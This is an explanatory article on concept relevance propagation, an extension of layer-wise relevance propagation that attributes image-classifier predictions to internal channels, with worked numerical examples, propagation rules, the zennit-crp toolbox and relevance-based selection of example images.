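# Concept relevance propagation: tracing a neural network's predictions to its internal concepts

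## Heatmaps, hidden channels and layer-wise relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network in terms of the features the network computes internally. If a network classifies a photograph as a dog, CRP assigns a share of the "dog" score to each internal feature detector and marks the pixels each share came from. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CRP as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers had mostly used to divide a score among the pixels alone.

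Both methods belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to find out why a trained model produced a particular output. This is hard because nobody writes down the model's rules. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples, and the weights come with no description of what they do.

### Channels, activations and output scores

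An image classifier takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and returns an output score for each class it can predict. Networks trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, return 1,000 scores. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

A neural network has a stack of layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer below. In a convolutional network, most layers consist of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the layer below, multiplies each value there by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number is called an activation, and it is large where the patch resembles the pattern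 in the weights. A channel is one filter applied at every position with the same weights, so it detects the same pattern anywhere in the image.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's output as a cube whose cells each hold one activation, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. In GoogLeNet, the classifier they studied, early layers responded to edges and later ones to more complex shapes and parts of objects. The last few layers of many classifiers are fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. These layers have no spatial positions, and each unit counts as a separate channel.

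### What a heatmap shows and leaves out

A heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to one output score. Red usually marks pixels that support the class, and blue marks pixels that count against it. Heatmaps are easy to read and are enough for many purposes, such as checking whether the score for "boat" came from the boat or from the water.

Heatmaps are less informative when a network relies on the same part of the image to recognise different classes. Achtibat and colleagues trained a network to tell 200 kinds of bird apart, and it classified 76% of test images correctly. For a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the heatmap is strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape, or both. The heatmaps also mark the head or upper body for almost every other bird, so they cannot explain why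 the network chose one species over another.

The same authors describe a second case, a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its heatmaps highlight the eye region for a small child, an adult of about thirty and a person over sixty. The heatmaps look similar, but the authors found that the network used different evidence for each face: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and distinct eyebrows for the adult, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person.

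The gap matters most when a network relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task. Some ImageNet photographs of safes carry a faint watermark across the middle, and a heatmap for the class "safe" can highlight that band. The heatmap doesn't show whether the network responded to the lettering or to the safe's door behind it, and a viewer who hasn't noticed the watermark will probably assume the door. Researchers also call shortcuts Clever Hans features, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

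Heatmaps are local explanations, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. Global methods describe what a channel responds to in general, for instance by collecting or synthesising images that activate it strongly. Olah and colleagues used such images to identify several channels in GoogLeNet that respond to floppy ears, each to slightly different degrees of droop and length. But these images don't show whether a floppy-ear channel contributed to the classification of a given photograph. CRP combines local and global explanation, so it needs both a score for each channel and a way to show what the channel encodes.

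In concept relevance propagation, a "concept" is whatever a channel encodes, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found single channels matching things people can name, such as fur or eyes, and for simplicity they assume that each channel encodes exactly one concept. They accept that this assumption often fails. Several channels may encode one concept together, a channel can be polysemantic (respond to several unrelated things), and some of what a network computes may match no human category. People choose names such as "red spot" by interpreting example images, and the network itself contains only the numbered channel.

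### How LRP divides a score

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed passing an output score back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it is distributed over the pixels. They call this quantity relevance. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

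Consider a unit j and the units i that feed into it. During the prediction, unit i has activation a_i and the connection to j has weight w_ij, so the contribution of i to j is

z_ij = a_i w_ij

and unit j adds up these contributions, z_j = Σ_i z_ij, before it applies its ReLU. Now suppose that j has already received the relevance R_j from above. LRP sends each unit i a share of it, in proportion to what i contributed:

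R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Bach and colleagues call this share a message. Unit i usually feeds several units in the next layer and receives a message from each, so its own relevance is the sum

R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output, where the relevance of the chosen class equals its score and that of every other class is zero. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. One pass from output to input takes about as much computation as a gradient and yields a relevance for every unit in every layer.

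The total stays the same from layer to layer. For any unit j the fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1, so j hands down exactly what it received:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j Σ_i (z_ij / z_j) R_j = Σ_j R_j

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this conservation of relevance to an electrical circuit, in which the current that flows into each node must also flow out. Conservation allows us to read relevance as a share of the score. The argument assumes that z_j is the sum of the contributions z_ij alone. Many networks add a constant, the bias, to each sum, and part of the relevance then goes to the bias unless the user divides it among the inputs.

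Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would also preserve the total. Bach and colleagues accordingly define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can meet, including the proportional formula. This formula is appealing because it sends relevance back along the same connections, and in the same proportions, as the contributions that produced the score.

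### A small network worked by hand

A network with three inputs and two hidden units can show what the procedure produces and what information the final heatmap loses. The inputs are 1, 2 and 1, and there are no biases. Hidden unit A has weights (1, 1, 0), so its value is 1 + 2 = 3. Hidden unit B has weights (0, 1, 2), so its value is 2 + 2 = 4. Both values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is 2A − 0.5B = 6 − 2 = 4.

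LRP starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. A contributed 6 to the output and B contributed −2, for a sum of 4, so A receives (6/4) × 4 = 6 and B receives (−2/4) × 4 = −2. One layer down, the first input contributed 1 to A and the second contributed 2, so A's relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4. The second and third inputs each contributed 2 to B, so B's relevance of −2 splits into −1 and −1.

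| | Through A | Through B | Relevance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input (1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second input (2) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Third input (1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Relevance of the hidden unit | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The right-hand column is the heatmap. It gives the second input a relevance of 3 but doesn't show that this is the sum of +4 through A and −1 through B. A network with no hidden units, whose output is twice the first input plus 1.5 times the second minus the third, gives the same score of 4 and the same heatmap of 2, 3 and −1. Only the middle columns of the table distinguish the two networks, and CRP recovers those columns by letting relevance flow through one chosen channel at a time.

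Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, build a general theory on this picture. Their basic unit is the walk, a path that visits one neuron in each layer from input to output. Four walks in the table have nonzero relevance. Adding up the relevance of the walks that start at one input gives that input's cell in the heatmap, and adding up the relevance of those that pass through one hidden unit gives that unit's relevance. A real network has an enormous number of walks, but LRP computes these sums without listing them.

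Two checks confirm the arithmetic. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by the gradient of the output, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes. The gradient here is (2, 1.5, −1), and multiplying it by the inputs (1, 2, 1) gives the same relevances of 2, 3 and −1. The second check is deletion, which means setting a value to zero and measuring the change in the output. Deleting A lowers the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6, and deleting the second input lowers it to 1, a drop of 3. These drops match the relevances because neither deletion switches a ReLU on or off. In deep networks many ReLUs do switch, so whether relevance matches the effect of deletion has to be tested.

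### Why practitioners mix several rules

The basic formula is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 100 from one neighbour and −99 from another, the sum is 1, so LRP sends back 100 times the unit's relevance to the first and −99 times to the second. A small change in the input could then change both figures greatly. If the sum is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. Researchers have therefore devised several propagation rules, which split relevance at a layer in slightly different ways. The original form of CRP uses three of them.

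The ε rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) × R_j

The division is then always possible, but some relevance is lost. With a deliberately large ε of 1, the output of the small network would pass 4.8 to A and −1.6 to B, which adds up to 3.2 rather than the original score of 4.

The z+ rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones only:

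R_(i←j) = z_ij⁺ / (Σ_i z_ij⁺) × R_j

Here z_ij⁺ is z_ij if that is positive and zero otherwise, so no share can exceed the relevance being distributed. This rule has the strongest theoretical justification of the three. The 2015 paper on deep Taylor decomposition treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations below it and expands that function to first order around a nearby point where its value is zero. For ReLU units with zero or negative biases, the terms of the expansion are the shares that the z+ rule assigns.

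The flat rule disregards weights and activations altogether and gives every connected unit below an equal share.

Achtibat and colleagues use the ε rule in fully connected layers, the z+ rule in convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first convolutional layer. The ε rule stays closest to what each unit contributed and keeps evidence against a class visible. But it behaves much like a gradient, and gradients become noisy when they pass through many ReLU layers, so Achtibat and colleagues use it only in the few layers near the output. The z+ rule is steadier across the many convolutional layers. The flat rule smooths the heatmap and makes it insensitive to how the user rescaled the pixel values beforehand.

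Other combinations of rules are in use. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for geoscience, describes a closely related combination as a recommended best practice. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, also keep the ε rule near the output but use two other rules for the middle and the bottom of the network.

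These choices change the relevance scores in the small network. Applying the z+ rule throughout gives A all 4 units of relevance and B none. The inputs then get about 1.33, 2.67 and 0, so the evidence against the class no longer appears. Using the basic rule at the output and the flat rule below it, with zero weights treated as missing connections, gives the inputs 3, 2 and −1, so the first input now ranks above the second. All of these results add up to 4. A relevance score is a share of the output under a particular set of rules, so comparing scores makes sense only when the rules are the same.

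LRP can also give different results for two networks that compute the same function but are implemented differently, so Achtibat and colleagues first merge certain auxiliary layers, which rescale activations, into their neighbours. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller suggests choosing among the rules by deleting pixels in order of relevance, most relevant first, and preferring the rule under which the network's score drops fastest.

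### Earlier work on relevance inside the network

LRP computes a relevance for every hidden unit, so the values that CRP builds on have been available since 2015. Most researchers treated them as a by-product. A few used them to prune networks or look for shortcuts, but did not try to interpret the individual units.

Achtibat and colleagues credit the deep Taylor paper with the first outline of an explanation that goes through a network's internal parts. That paper's opening example is a network that detects the digit 0 in an image that also contains a distracting digit. The method divides the network's score among three hidden neurons, then sends each neuron's share down to the pixels separately. The paper merges the three results into a single heatmap without examining each one.

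The 2017 tutorial comes closer. Montavon and colleagues briefly note that a method that propagates a quantity through the network can keep only the part that flows through a certain neuron or feature map (another name for a channel). This would separate components that the heatmap otherwise mixes together. Of the five explanation methods they compare, only relevance propagation allows both this filtering and the pooling of scores over groups of pixels. They did not develop filtering further in the tutorial, but Achtibat and colleagues cite the passage as the idea that their method develops.

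Olah and colleagues came to internal attribution through the design of visual interfaces. They objected to heatmaps because a single pixel is a poor unit of explanation. Its meaning depends on its neighbours, and it is far removed from an idea such as "labrador". They attributed the output to channels instead. Their formula multiplies a channel's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. In the small network, this gives 6 for A and −2 for B, the same as LRP. In their interface, an icon shows the kind of image each important channel responds to, and clicking it leads to the lower channels that contributed most.

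They acknowledged that a person would need hours to work through the many channels that each affect the output slightly, and that a single total per channel discards the positions at which the channel mattered. To address this, they grouped channels and positions with a matrix factorisation, which they had to recompute for every image.

Achtibat and colleagues also object that the formula is a linear approximation to a network that may be far from linear, and that the icons show what activates a channel most, which may not be what the network uses it for. The interface's heatmaps have a similar problem. When the user points at a channel, the heatmap shows where the channel was active, but activity is a poor guide to support for a class. In the small network, B has the higher activation of the two hidden units, 4 against 3, but it lowers the score.

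## Restricting the backward pass to chosen concepts

Explaining a classifier with LRP already restricts the backward pass once, by starting from one class score and setting the others to zero. CRP applies the same restriction at a hidden layer. It keeps the relevance of the channels the user has chosen, sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and uses LRP to propagate the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

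Achtibat and colleagues use handwritten digits to show what happens when the backward pass isn't restricted to one output. If LRP starts from all the output scores, the result is the sum of the heatmaps for all the digits. A stroke can support one digit and count against another, so red and blue in this sum no longer mean "for" or "against" any particular digit. The heatmap for a single class has a similar problem, because it adds together the contributions of all the hidden channels.

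### The conditional formula

Achtibat and colleagues record the user's choices in a condition set, written θ, which lists the outputs and channels through which relevance may flow. For a photograph of a dog, the set {output: dog} gives the ordinary heatmap. The set {output: dog, hidden layer: fur}, where "fur" stands in for a channel number, gives a concept-conditional heatmap, which shows what that channel contributed to the "dog" score.

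In ordinary LRP, unit j sends the message (z_ij / z_j) R_j to unit i in the layer below. CRP adds one factor:

R_(i←j)(x | θ ∪ θ_l) = (z_ij / z_j) · [Σ_(c ∈ θ_l) δ_jc] · R_j(x | θ)

Here x is the input image, θ holds the conditions that already apply in the layers above, and θ_l lists the permitted channels in layer l, the layer containing j. The Kronecker delta δ_jc is 1 if j and c are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum in square brackets is 1 if j is on the list and 0 if it isn't. For a layer without a list, Achtibat and colleagues set this factor to 1 for every unit, which leaves the flow unrestricted.

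A channel in a convolutional layer has one unit at every position. Each unit then needs three indices, p and q for the position and j for the channel, and the condition applies only to the channel:

R_(i←(p,q,j))(x | θ ∪ θ_l) = (z_i(p,q,j) / z_(p,q,j)) · [Σ_(c ∈ θ_l) δ_jc] · R_(p,q,j)(x | θ)

Choosing the fur channel therefore keeps its relevance at every position, so the user doesn't need to know in advance where in the photograph the channel mattered.

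In the small network with hidden units A and B, the condition set {output, A} sets the extra factor to 1 for A and 0 for B, so the inputs receive 2, 4 and 0. Under {output, B}, they receive 0, −1 and −1. These two sets of values are the middle columns of the earlier table, and they add up to the ordinary heatmap.

Every propagation rule, including the ε, z+ and flat rules, multiplies R_j by a fraction that depends only on the forward pass, so sending the relevance down in separate parts gives the same total as sending it down all at once. In a plain stack of layers, the ordinary heatmap is therefore the sum of the conditional heatmaps of all the channels in any one layer.

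The mask affects only the backward pass, so masking a channel doesn't change the network's prediction, whereas deleting it could. CRP divides up the score that the network produced with all its channels working.

### Combining conditions

Relevance may pass through any of the channels listed for a layer, like a logical OR, but it has to get through the mask in every restricted layer, like a logical AND. In the terms Xiong and colleagues use for LRP, a condition set keeps only the walks that pass through a permitted unit in every restricted layer.

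The small network illustrates both if we treat its inputs as one more layer. Restricting the flow to A and the second input leaves a relevance of 4. Also allowing B, still with only the second input, leaves 4 − 1 = 3.

Adding an alternative lowered the result, so the comparison with logic is only approximate. Relevance can be positive or negative, and an OR adds the contributions of its channels, so two channels with strong but opposite effects can produce a nearly blank joint map. An AND requires the same flow of relevance to pass through both channels, but the two concepts don't have to be visible at the same spot in the image.

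Each condition set yields one map, so comparing the concepts of fur and eyes takes two condition sets and two backward passes, which the software can run as a batch. Setting conditions in successive hidden layers shows how a high-level concept draws on simpler ones, and composition graphs are built from these chains of conditions.

### How much a concept contributes

Adding up a conditional heatmap gives the concept's total score for the prediction:

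R(x | θ) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

The index i runs over the units of any layer at or below the lowest restricted one. If every rule conserves relevance, the choice of layer makes no difference. In the small network, A scores 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 and B scores 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, the same relevances they had in the hidden layer. An ordinary LRP pass therefore gives the total scores, and the conditional passes are needed only to show where in the image each score came from. Some rules, such as the ε rule, lose relevance on the way down, so comparing two concepts fairly requires summing their relevance at the same layer.

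Restricting the sum to a region I of the image, such as the dog's head, gives a region score:

R_I(x | θ) = Σ_(i ∈ I) R_i(x | θ)

For a region made up of the first two inputs of the small network, A scores 6 and B scores −1. Region scores take more computation than total scores because every channel needs its own conditional pass. Adding up a channel's relevance inside the region requires first propagating the relevance that went through that channel to the pixels.

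Achtibat and colleagues apply region scores to a photograph of a cat and a dog that VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, labels "tabby cat". The most relevant channel in the layer they examine responds to cats' heads and fur. It holds only 5.8% of the total relevance, so the evidence is spread widely across channels. A small amount of relevance falls on some flowers at the bottom of the picture, although none of the leading channels they first looked at seemed to respond to flowers. Within that region, the two most relevant channels respond to flowerpots (6.1% of the relevance there) and pasture (5.4%). The network thus used vegetation as slight evidence for a cat.

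Comparing scores between images requires care because LRP starts from the class score. All channels get more relevance in a photograph with a high class score than in one with a low score. When this is unwanted, Achtibat and colleagues suggest dividing each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer. A and B would then score 6/8 = 0.75 and −2/8 = −0.25. The corrected scores no longer reflect how strongly the network predicted the class.

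### Small bright spots and large faint areas

A quick look at a heatmap can mislead a reader about which concepts matter most. For one photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues compute conditional heatmaps for three concepts they call fur, eye and snout. The fur relevance is spread over a large part of the animal, while the eye and snout relevance is concentrated in small areas that overlap at the dog's eye, where it adds up. The eye therefore stands out in the ordinary heatmap, even though the fur concept has a higher total score than the eye concept.

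As a made-up example, suppose the fur channel gives 10,000 pixels a relevance of 0.01 each, and the eye channel gives 200 pixels a relevance of 0.2 each. Each eye pixel has 20 times the relevance of a fur pixel, but the total is 100 for fur and only 40 for the eye.

Similarly, the ordinary heatmap for the Northern Flicker is strongest on the head, but dotted texture has the highest total score, and the conditional heatmaps show the dots on the bird's torso.

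Colour scales can also mislead. Achtibat and colleagues normally divide each heatmap by its largest absolute value, so the strongest pixel always gets the deepest red or blue, and a map with a tiny total score can look as vivid as one with a large score. When they compare several channels on the same image, they divide all the maps by a common maximum. Without that step, readers need the total scores next to the pictures to compare the maps' strength.

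### Evidence against a class

A channel can be active and still lower the score, as B does. Achtibat and colleagues examine four channels of a VGG-16 network that respond to buttons or keys. In a photograph of a remote control, they are active in overlapping areas, but their relevance differs. Two of them, which respond to round buttons, have positive relevance for the class "remote control". A third, which responds to typical keyboard layouts, has negative relevance. When the photograph shows a laptop and the class is "laptop", the signs are almost reversed.

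The fourth channel responds to both round and angular buttons and has little or no relevance in either case, although it is highly relevant for the class "typewriter keyboard". A relevance score near zero therefore doesn't mean the concept is missing from the image. The channel may have been active without affecting this class, or its positive and negative contributions at different positions may have cancelled out.

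The amount of negative relevance depends on the propagation rules. The z+ and flat rules multiply relevance by non-negative fractions, so they can pass negative relevance down but cannot create it. In the mixture of rules that Achtibat and colleagues use, negative relevance can arise only in the fully connected layers near the output, where the ε rule applies. If a network weighs one feature against another entirely within its convolutional layers, the outweighed feature will not appear in blue. A map without blue is therefore weak evidence that nothing counted against the class.

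A concept with positive relevance for one class doesn't necessarily distinguish it from other classes, because a channel that raises every score by the same amount has positive relevance for all of them. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this problem in a network that reads stretches of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible each one is in 12 cell types. Most of the signal is common to all 12, so the researchers subtract each channel's average relevance across the cell types and test only the remaining differences.

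### Where a channel is used and where it is active

CRP can start at a channel instead of a class output. The user sets the channel's relevance at each position equal to its activation there, sets all other channels in the layer to zero, and propagates relevance down from that layer, so nothing above it affects the result. The resulting map shows where the network detected the concept, whereas a map started at a class output shows where the concept contributed to that output.

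In the small network, seeding at the activations of A and B instead of at the output gives the following maps:

| Starting point and channel | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, through A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Activation of A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Output, through B | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Activation of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

B depends on the second and third inputs, and both of its maps highlight them, but only the map seeded at the output shows that B lowered the score.

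For each unit here, the two maps differ only by a constant factor. In a convolutional layer, they can also differ in shape, because a channel has a separate relevance at every position. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat, and one channel responds to the eyes of both. The map seeded at the channel's activation marks both animals' eyes, while the map seeded at "dog" may mark only the dog's eyes, or show the cat's eyes in blue if they counted against the class.

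Activation seeding can also locate what a channel responds to in an image. A common method is to enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image, but the result is blurred because the grid is coarse. Propagating the activations down to the pixels gives a sharper picture, and it also works for fully connected layers, which have no grid to enlarge. Achtibat and colleagues use such maps to mask out irrelevant parts of reference examples, the dataset images that show a person what a channel encodes.

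The choice of seed should depend on the question. To find which DNA patterns a channel uses when the network predicts accessibility in a particular cell type, the researchers in the zebrafish study use maps seeded at the output for that cell type. Computing these maps for every cell type on the same stretches of DNA also lets them compare the channel's role across cell types. They reserve activation seeding for describing what a channel detects regardless of cell type.

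### The zennit-crp toolbox

Achtibat and colleagues provide an open-source implementation called zennit-crp. It extends Zennit, a library that computes LRP for networks written in the PyTorch framework. PyTorch computes gradients by working backwards through a network. As Zennit's *Getting started* explains, the library overwrites these gradients so that the same backward pass yields relevance. CRP then only has to multiply the relevance at the chosen layer by a mask of ones and zeros, so a conditional heatmap takes about as much computation as an ordinary one.

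The user writes each condition set as a short list of layers and channels. The toolbox's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), *zennit crp*, gives the example `{'features.27': [50], 'y': [1]}`, which follows channel 50 of the layer "features.27" for output 1. The toolbox returns the heatmap and the prediction, along with the activations and relevances of any layers the user asked it to record. By default it treats each channel as a concept, but users can define concepts differently, for example as a direction that combines several channels.

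*Concept Relevance Propagation*, an introduction from Fraunhofer HHI, where the method originated, divides the work into two stages. Users first collect reference examples for the channels, which they do only once. Then, for each prediction, an ordinary LRP pass ranks the channels, and conditional passes locate the leading ones in the image. Achtibat and colleagues report that this second stage takes less than a second on a single graphics card. A full ranking by region score requires conditional heatmaps for every channel, and computing them for all 512 channels of one VGG-16 layer took 8 to 12 seconds, depending on the card.

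The software, zennit-crp, has changed little since the method was published. Version 0.6.0 dates from 2023 and was still the version on PyPI in March 2026. PyPI describes the project as stable and under active development, but the documentation is unfinished and a tool for drawing composition graphs is still planned. Zennit has reached version 1.0.0, according to the *zennit* entry in Cloudsmith, a commercial package registry. But the zebrafish study used zennit-crp 0.6.0 with Zennit 0.4.6, the same versions that Achtibat and colleagues had used. These versions are a good choice for repeating their experiments.

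Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* also implements the method in the programming language Julia. The user chooses the propagation rules and one layer, then either names the channels or asks for the most relevant ones. The program returns a separate heatmap for each channel.

### What the method requires of a network

CRP can rank the channels within a layer automatically, but someone has to choose the layer. Achtibat and colleagues chose layers from the upper, middle and lower parts of their networks more or less arbitrarily, for illustration. They suggest starting near the output, where concepts tend to be more abstract and more specific to a class. Scores can be added only within a layer, because each layer in a plain stack divides up the same output score, and channels in different layers may account for the same evidence.

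Every operation in the network also needs a propagation rule. Zennit assigns rules to the network's modules and, where necessary, first rewrites parts of the network into a standard form (*Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*). It works only if every part of the model, including the activation functions, is a PyTorch module. A ReLU written as an ordinary function call would have to be replaced with a module before the analysis.

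Whether the method applies depends more on a network's operations than on its task. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022), from the same research group, extends the same filter on the backward pass from classifiers to networks that outline or locate objects.

Achtibat and colleagues describe CRP as applicable to almost any model. They say LRP can in theory handle any network whose computations form no loops, but different architectures may need specially adapted rules, and no library contains all the variants. The zebrafish researchers instead designed their network around the method. They left out max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and a fully connected readout, because they considered both harmful to the conservation of relevance. They also left out batch normalisation, a rescaling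 step, after finding that it distorted the CRP scores. Achtibat and colleagues apply CRP to VGG-16 networks that contain all three, merging the batch normalisation into neighbouring layers. CRP can therefore be used with these operations, but its scores depend on how the software handles them.

Skip connections cause a different difficulty. In a residual network (ResNet), a block of layers adds its input to its result, so information can bypass the layers inside the block on the way forward, and relevance can bypass them on the way back. Suppose the small network also added its first input directly to the output. The output would rise from 4 to 5, and LRP would send 6 through A, −2 through B and 1 straight to the first input. The scores of A and B would still add up to 4, one less than the new output.

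A mask on the hidden layer doesn't block that last unit of relevance. Under the condition set {output, A}, the inputs should receive 2, 4 and 0. If the software masks B but leaves the skip connection open, they receive 3, 4 and 0, and the map attributes relevance to A that never passed through it. The software must therefore block the skip connection too, or the user can place the condition after the addition that joins the two routes, so that all the relevance passes through the masked layer.

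## Finding examples that show what a channel is used for

CRP's scores and conditional heatmaps don't reveal what a channel encodes, so researchers usually compare the images that strongly involve the channel to find what they have in common.

Some researchers synthesise such images by adjusting pixels until the activation is high. Achtibat and colleagues prefer photographs from an existing dataset, because people in earlier user studies found synthetic images more abstract and harder to interpret. A viewer can look at only a handful of the tens of thousands of photographs, so the result depends on how the software picks them. The usual method, activation maximization (ActMax), picks the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximization (RelMax), which picks the images where the channel was most relevant to the prediction.

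### Two ways to rank a dataset

Both methods give every image in the dataset a score, sort the images from highest to lowest and keep the first few, often eight. A convolutional channel has a unit at every position, so the methods need a way to turn many values into one score. ActMax uses either the sum or the maximum of the activations z_i:

T_sum(x) = Σ_i z_i(x)

T_max(x) = max_i z_i(x)

RelMax puts relevance in the place of activation:

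T_sum(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

T_max(x) = max_i R_i(x | θ)

Here x is the image and i runs over the channel's positions. The sum favours images in which a pattern recurs or covers a large area, as a texture does, while the maximum favours images with one strong instance, which may cover only a small area.

The condition set θ specifies the output at which the relevance starts, which can be the image's true class, the class the network predicted, or any other class the user chooses. In terms of the walks that Xiong and colleagues use, RelMax selects images in which the walks between the channel and that output carry the most relevance, whichever pixels they start from.

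ActMax needs one forward pass per image, and RelMax also needs one ordinary LRP pass, which covers every channel at once. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 in 21 to 27 minutes, depending on the graphics card.

### Why a strong activation can have no relevance

Suppose that two channels feed a single output unit, which computes

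y = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and that we want an example image for x1. One image gives activations of (5, 6). The difference is −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and there is no relevance to hand down. Another image gives (2, 1). Now y is 1, and the basic LRP rule assigns a relevance of 2 to x1 and −1 to x2. ActMax prefers the image with activations (5, 6), because 5 is more than 2. RelMax prefers (2, 1), because x1 had no effect on the output in the other image.

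The same thing can happen wherever a later unit weighs one channel against another. Achtibat and colleagues looked for it in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. They averaged activation and relevance over many images at each position of one channel, and the two averages had a correlation of only 0.111 across positions. For a single, strongly active unit, the correlation between activation and relevance across images was 0.547. The second figure matters more for choosing examples because ActMax and RelMax rank images, not positions. It suggests that the two rankings are related but far from identical, although it describes only one unit.

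### Reptile scales and yellow feathers

Channel 350 in one of VGG-16's upper convolutional layers shows how much the choice can matter. The images that activate it most show intensely coloured cars and vegetables with a rough surface. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are vehicles, such as ambulances and fire trucks, and the other two are bananas and artichokes.

The RelMax images are mostly grey. The channel is most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the channel's response to coarse patterns mainly to recognise reptiles. Bananas and artichokes have a texture similar to reptile scales, and their strong colours raise the activation beyond the level useful to the network.

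The channel's scores for single images fit this reading. For the top RelMax image, an alligator, channel 350 is the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. For the top ActMax image, an ambulance, it ranks 27th with 0.8%. Achtibat and colleagues call that contribution insignificant, but "minor" would be fairer, since 0.8% is about four times an even share among the layer's 512 channels.

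In the first layer of the bird classifier, channels 38 and 55 both activate most strongly on green, so their ActMax images look alike. The RelMax images for channel 55 show yellow instead. In a photograph of a bird with both colours, channel 38's relevance peaks on a green patch and channel 55's on a yellow one.

First-layer filters apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so their weights provide a check here that doesn't depend on LRP. Both filters have large positive weights for green. Channel 38 also has strong negative weights for red, while channel 55 has them for blue, the opposite of yellow. When the researchers fed in patches of uniform colour and added red to the green, the activation of channel 38 dropped sharply and that of channel 55 barely changed. Channel 55 therefore responds to yellow as well as green. The ActMax images didn't show this because pure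 green activates the channel slightly more.

ActMax correctly shows what activates channel 55 most strongly, and RelMax correctly shows which of the stimuli it responds to matter for classifying birds. The two methods also differ on a VGG-16 channel that ActMax links to thin white lines and RelMax to lettering, which led the researchers to the watermarks in ImageNet.

### Choosing between the sum and the maximum

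The user rarely knows in advance whether a channel encodes something small or something spread out, and ActMax's results depend heavily on whether it uses the maximum. For one VGG-16 channel, three of the four sets of examples have a maritime theme, which fits the classes that rely on the channel most, such as scuba divers and tiger sharks. The fourth set, from ActMax with the maximum, mostly shows the legs of long-haired dogs. Water usually fills much of a picture, so the single highest activation is a poor way to find examples for a channel that encodes it.

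The reverse happens with a channel that the network uses for bow ties and neckties. ActMax with the sum returns round shapes and the colour orange, while the other three sets show ties. A tie is small and usually appears once, so its activations add up to less than those of a weaker pattern that covers the whole image.

Achtibat and colleagues then compared sets of 8 and 32 example images for the channels in every convolutional layer of VGG-16. The sets chosen by sum and by maximum generally shared more images under RelMax than under ActMax. ActMax and RelMax agreed more with each other when both used the sum, but even then the overlap between their sets stayed below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

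Overlap is a rough measure. Thousands of ImageNet photographs contain red stripes, so two sets for a red-stripe channel can both be accurate without sharing an image. Achtibat and colleagues give this as the reason for the low overlaps in the early layers, and they treat the whole calculation as an approximation. RelMax is more stable in these results, and the two methods usually pick different photographs. But the results don't establish which photographs describe a channel better, because a method could return the same misleading images under both settings.

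### Cropping and masking the examples

A full photograph contains many things besides the one a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues say they were misled by their own examples. In one set, they noticed a striking red dot on a bird's head and a blue spark on a drilling machine, but the channel was responding to stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks elsewhere in the picture of the machine.

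The first of two steps for narrowing the view is to crop each photograph to the receptive field of the channel's most active or most relevant unit, which is the part of the image that can affect that unit. LRP's flat rule finds this field without extra software. The user sets the relevance of the chosen unit to 1 and that of all others to 0, then propagates relevance downwards with the flat rule in every layer. Every pixel connected to the unit receives some relevance and all others receive none, so a box around the nonzero pixels gives the crop. Units near the edge of a layer have smaller fields because part of their filter lies outside the picture.

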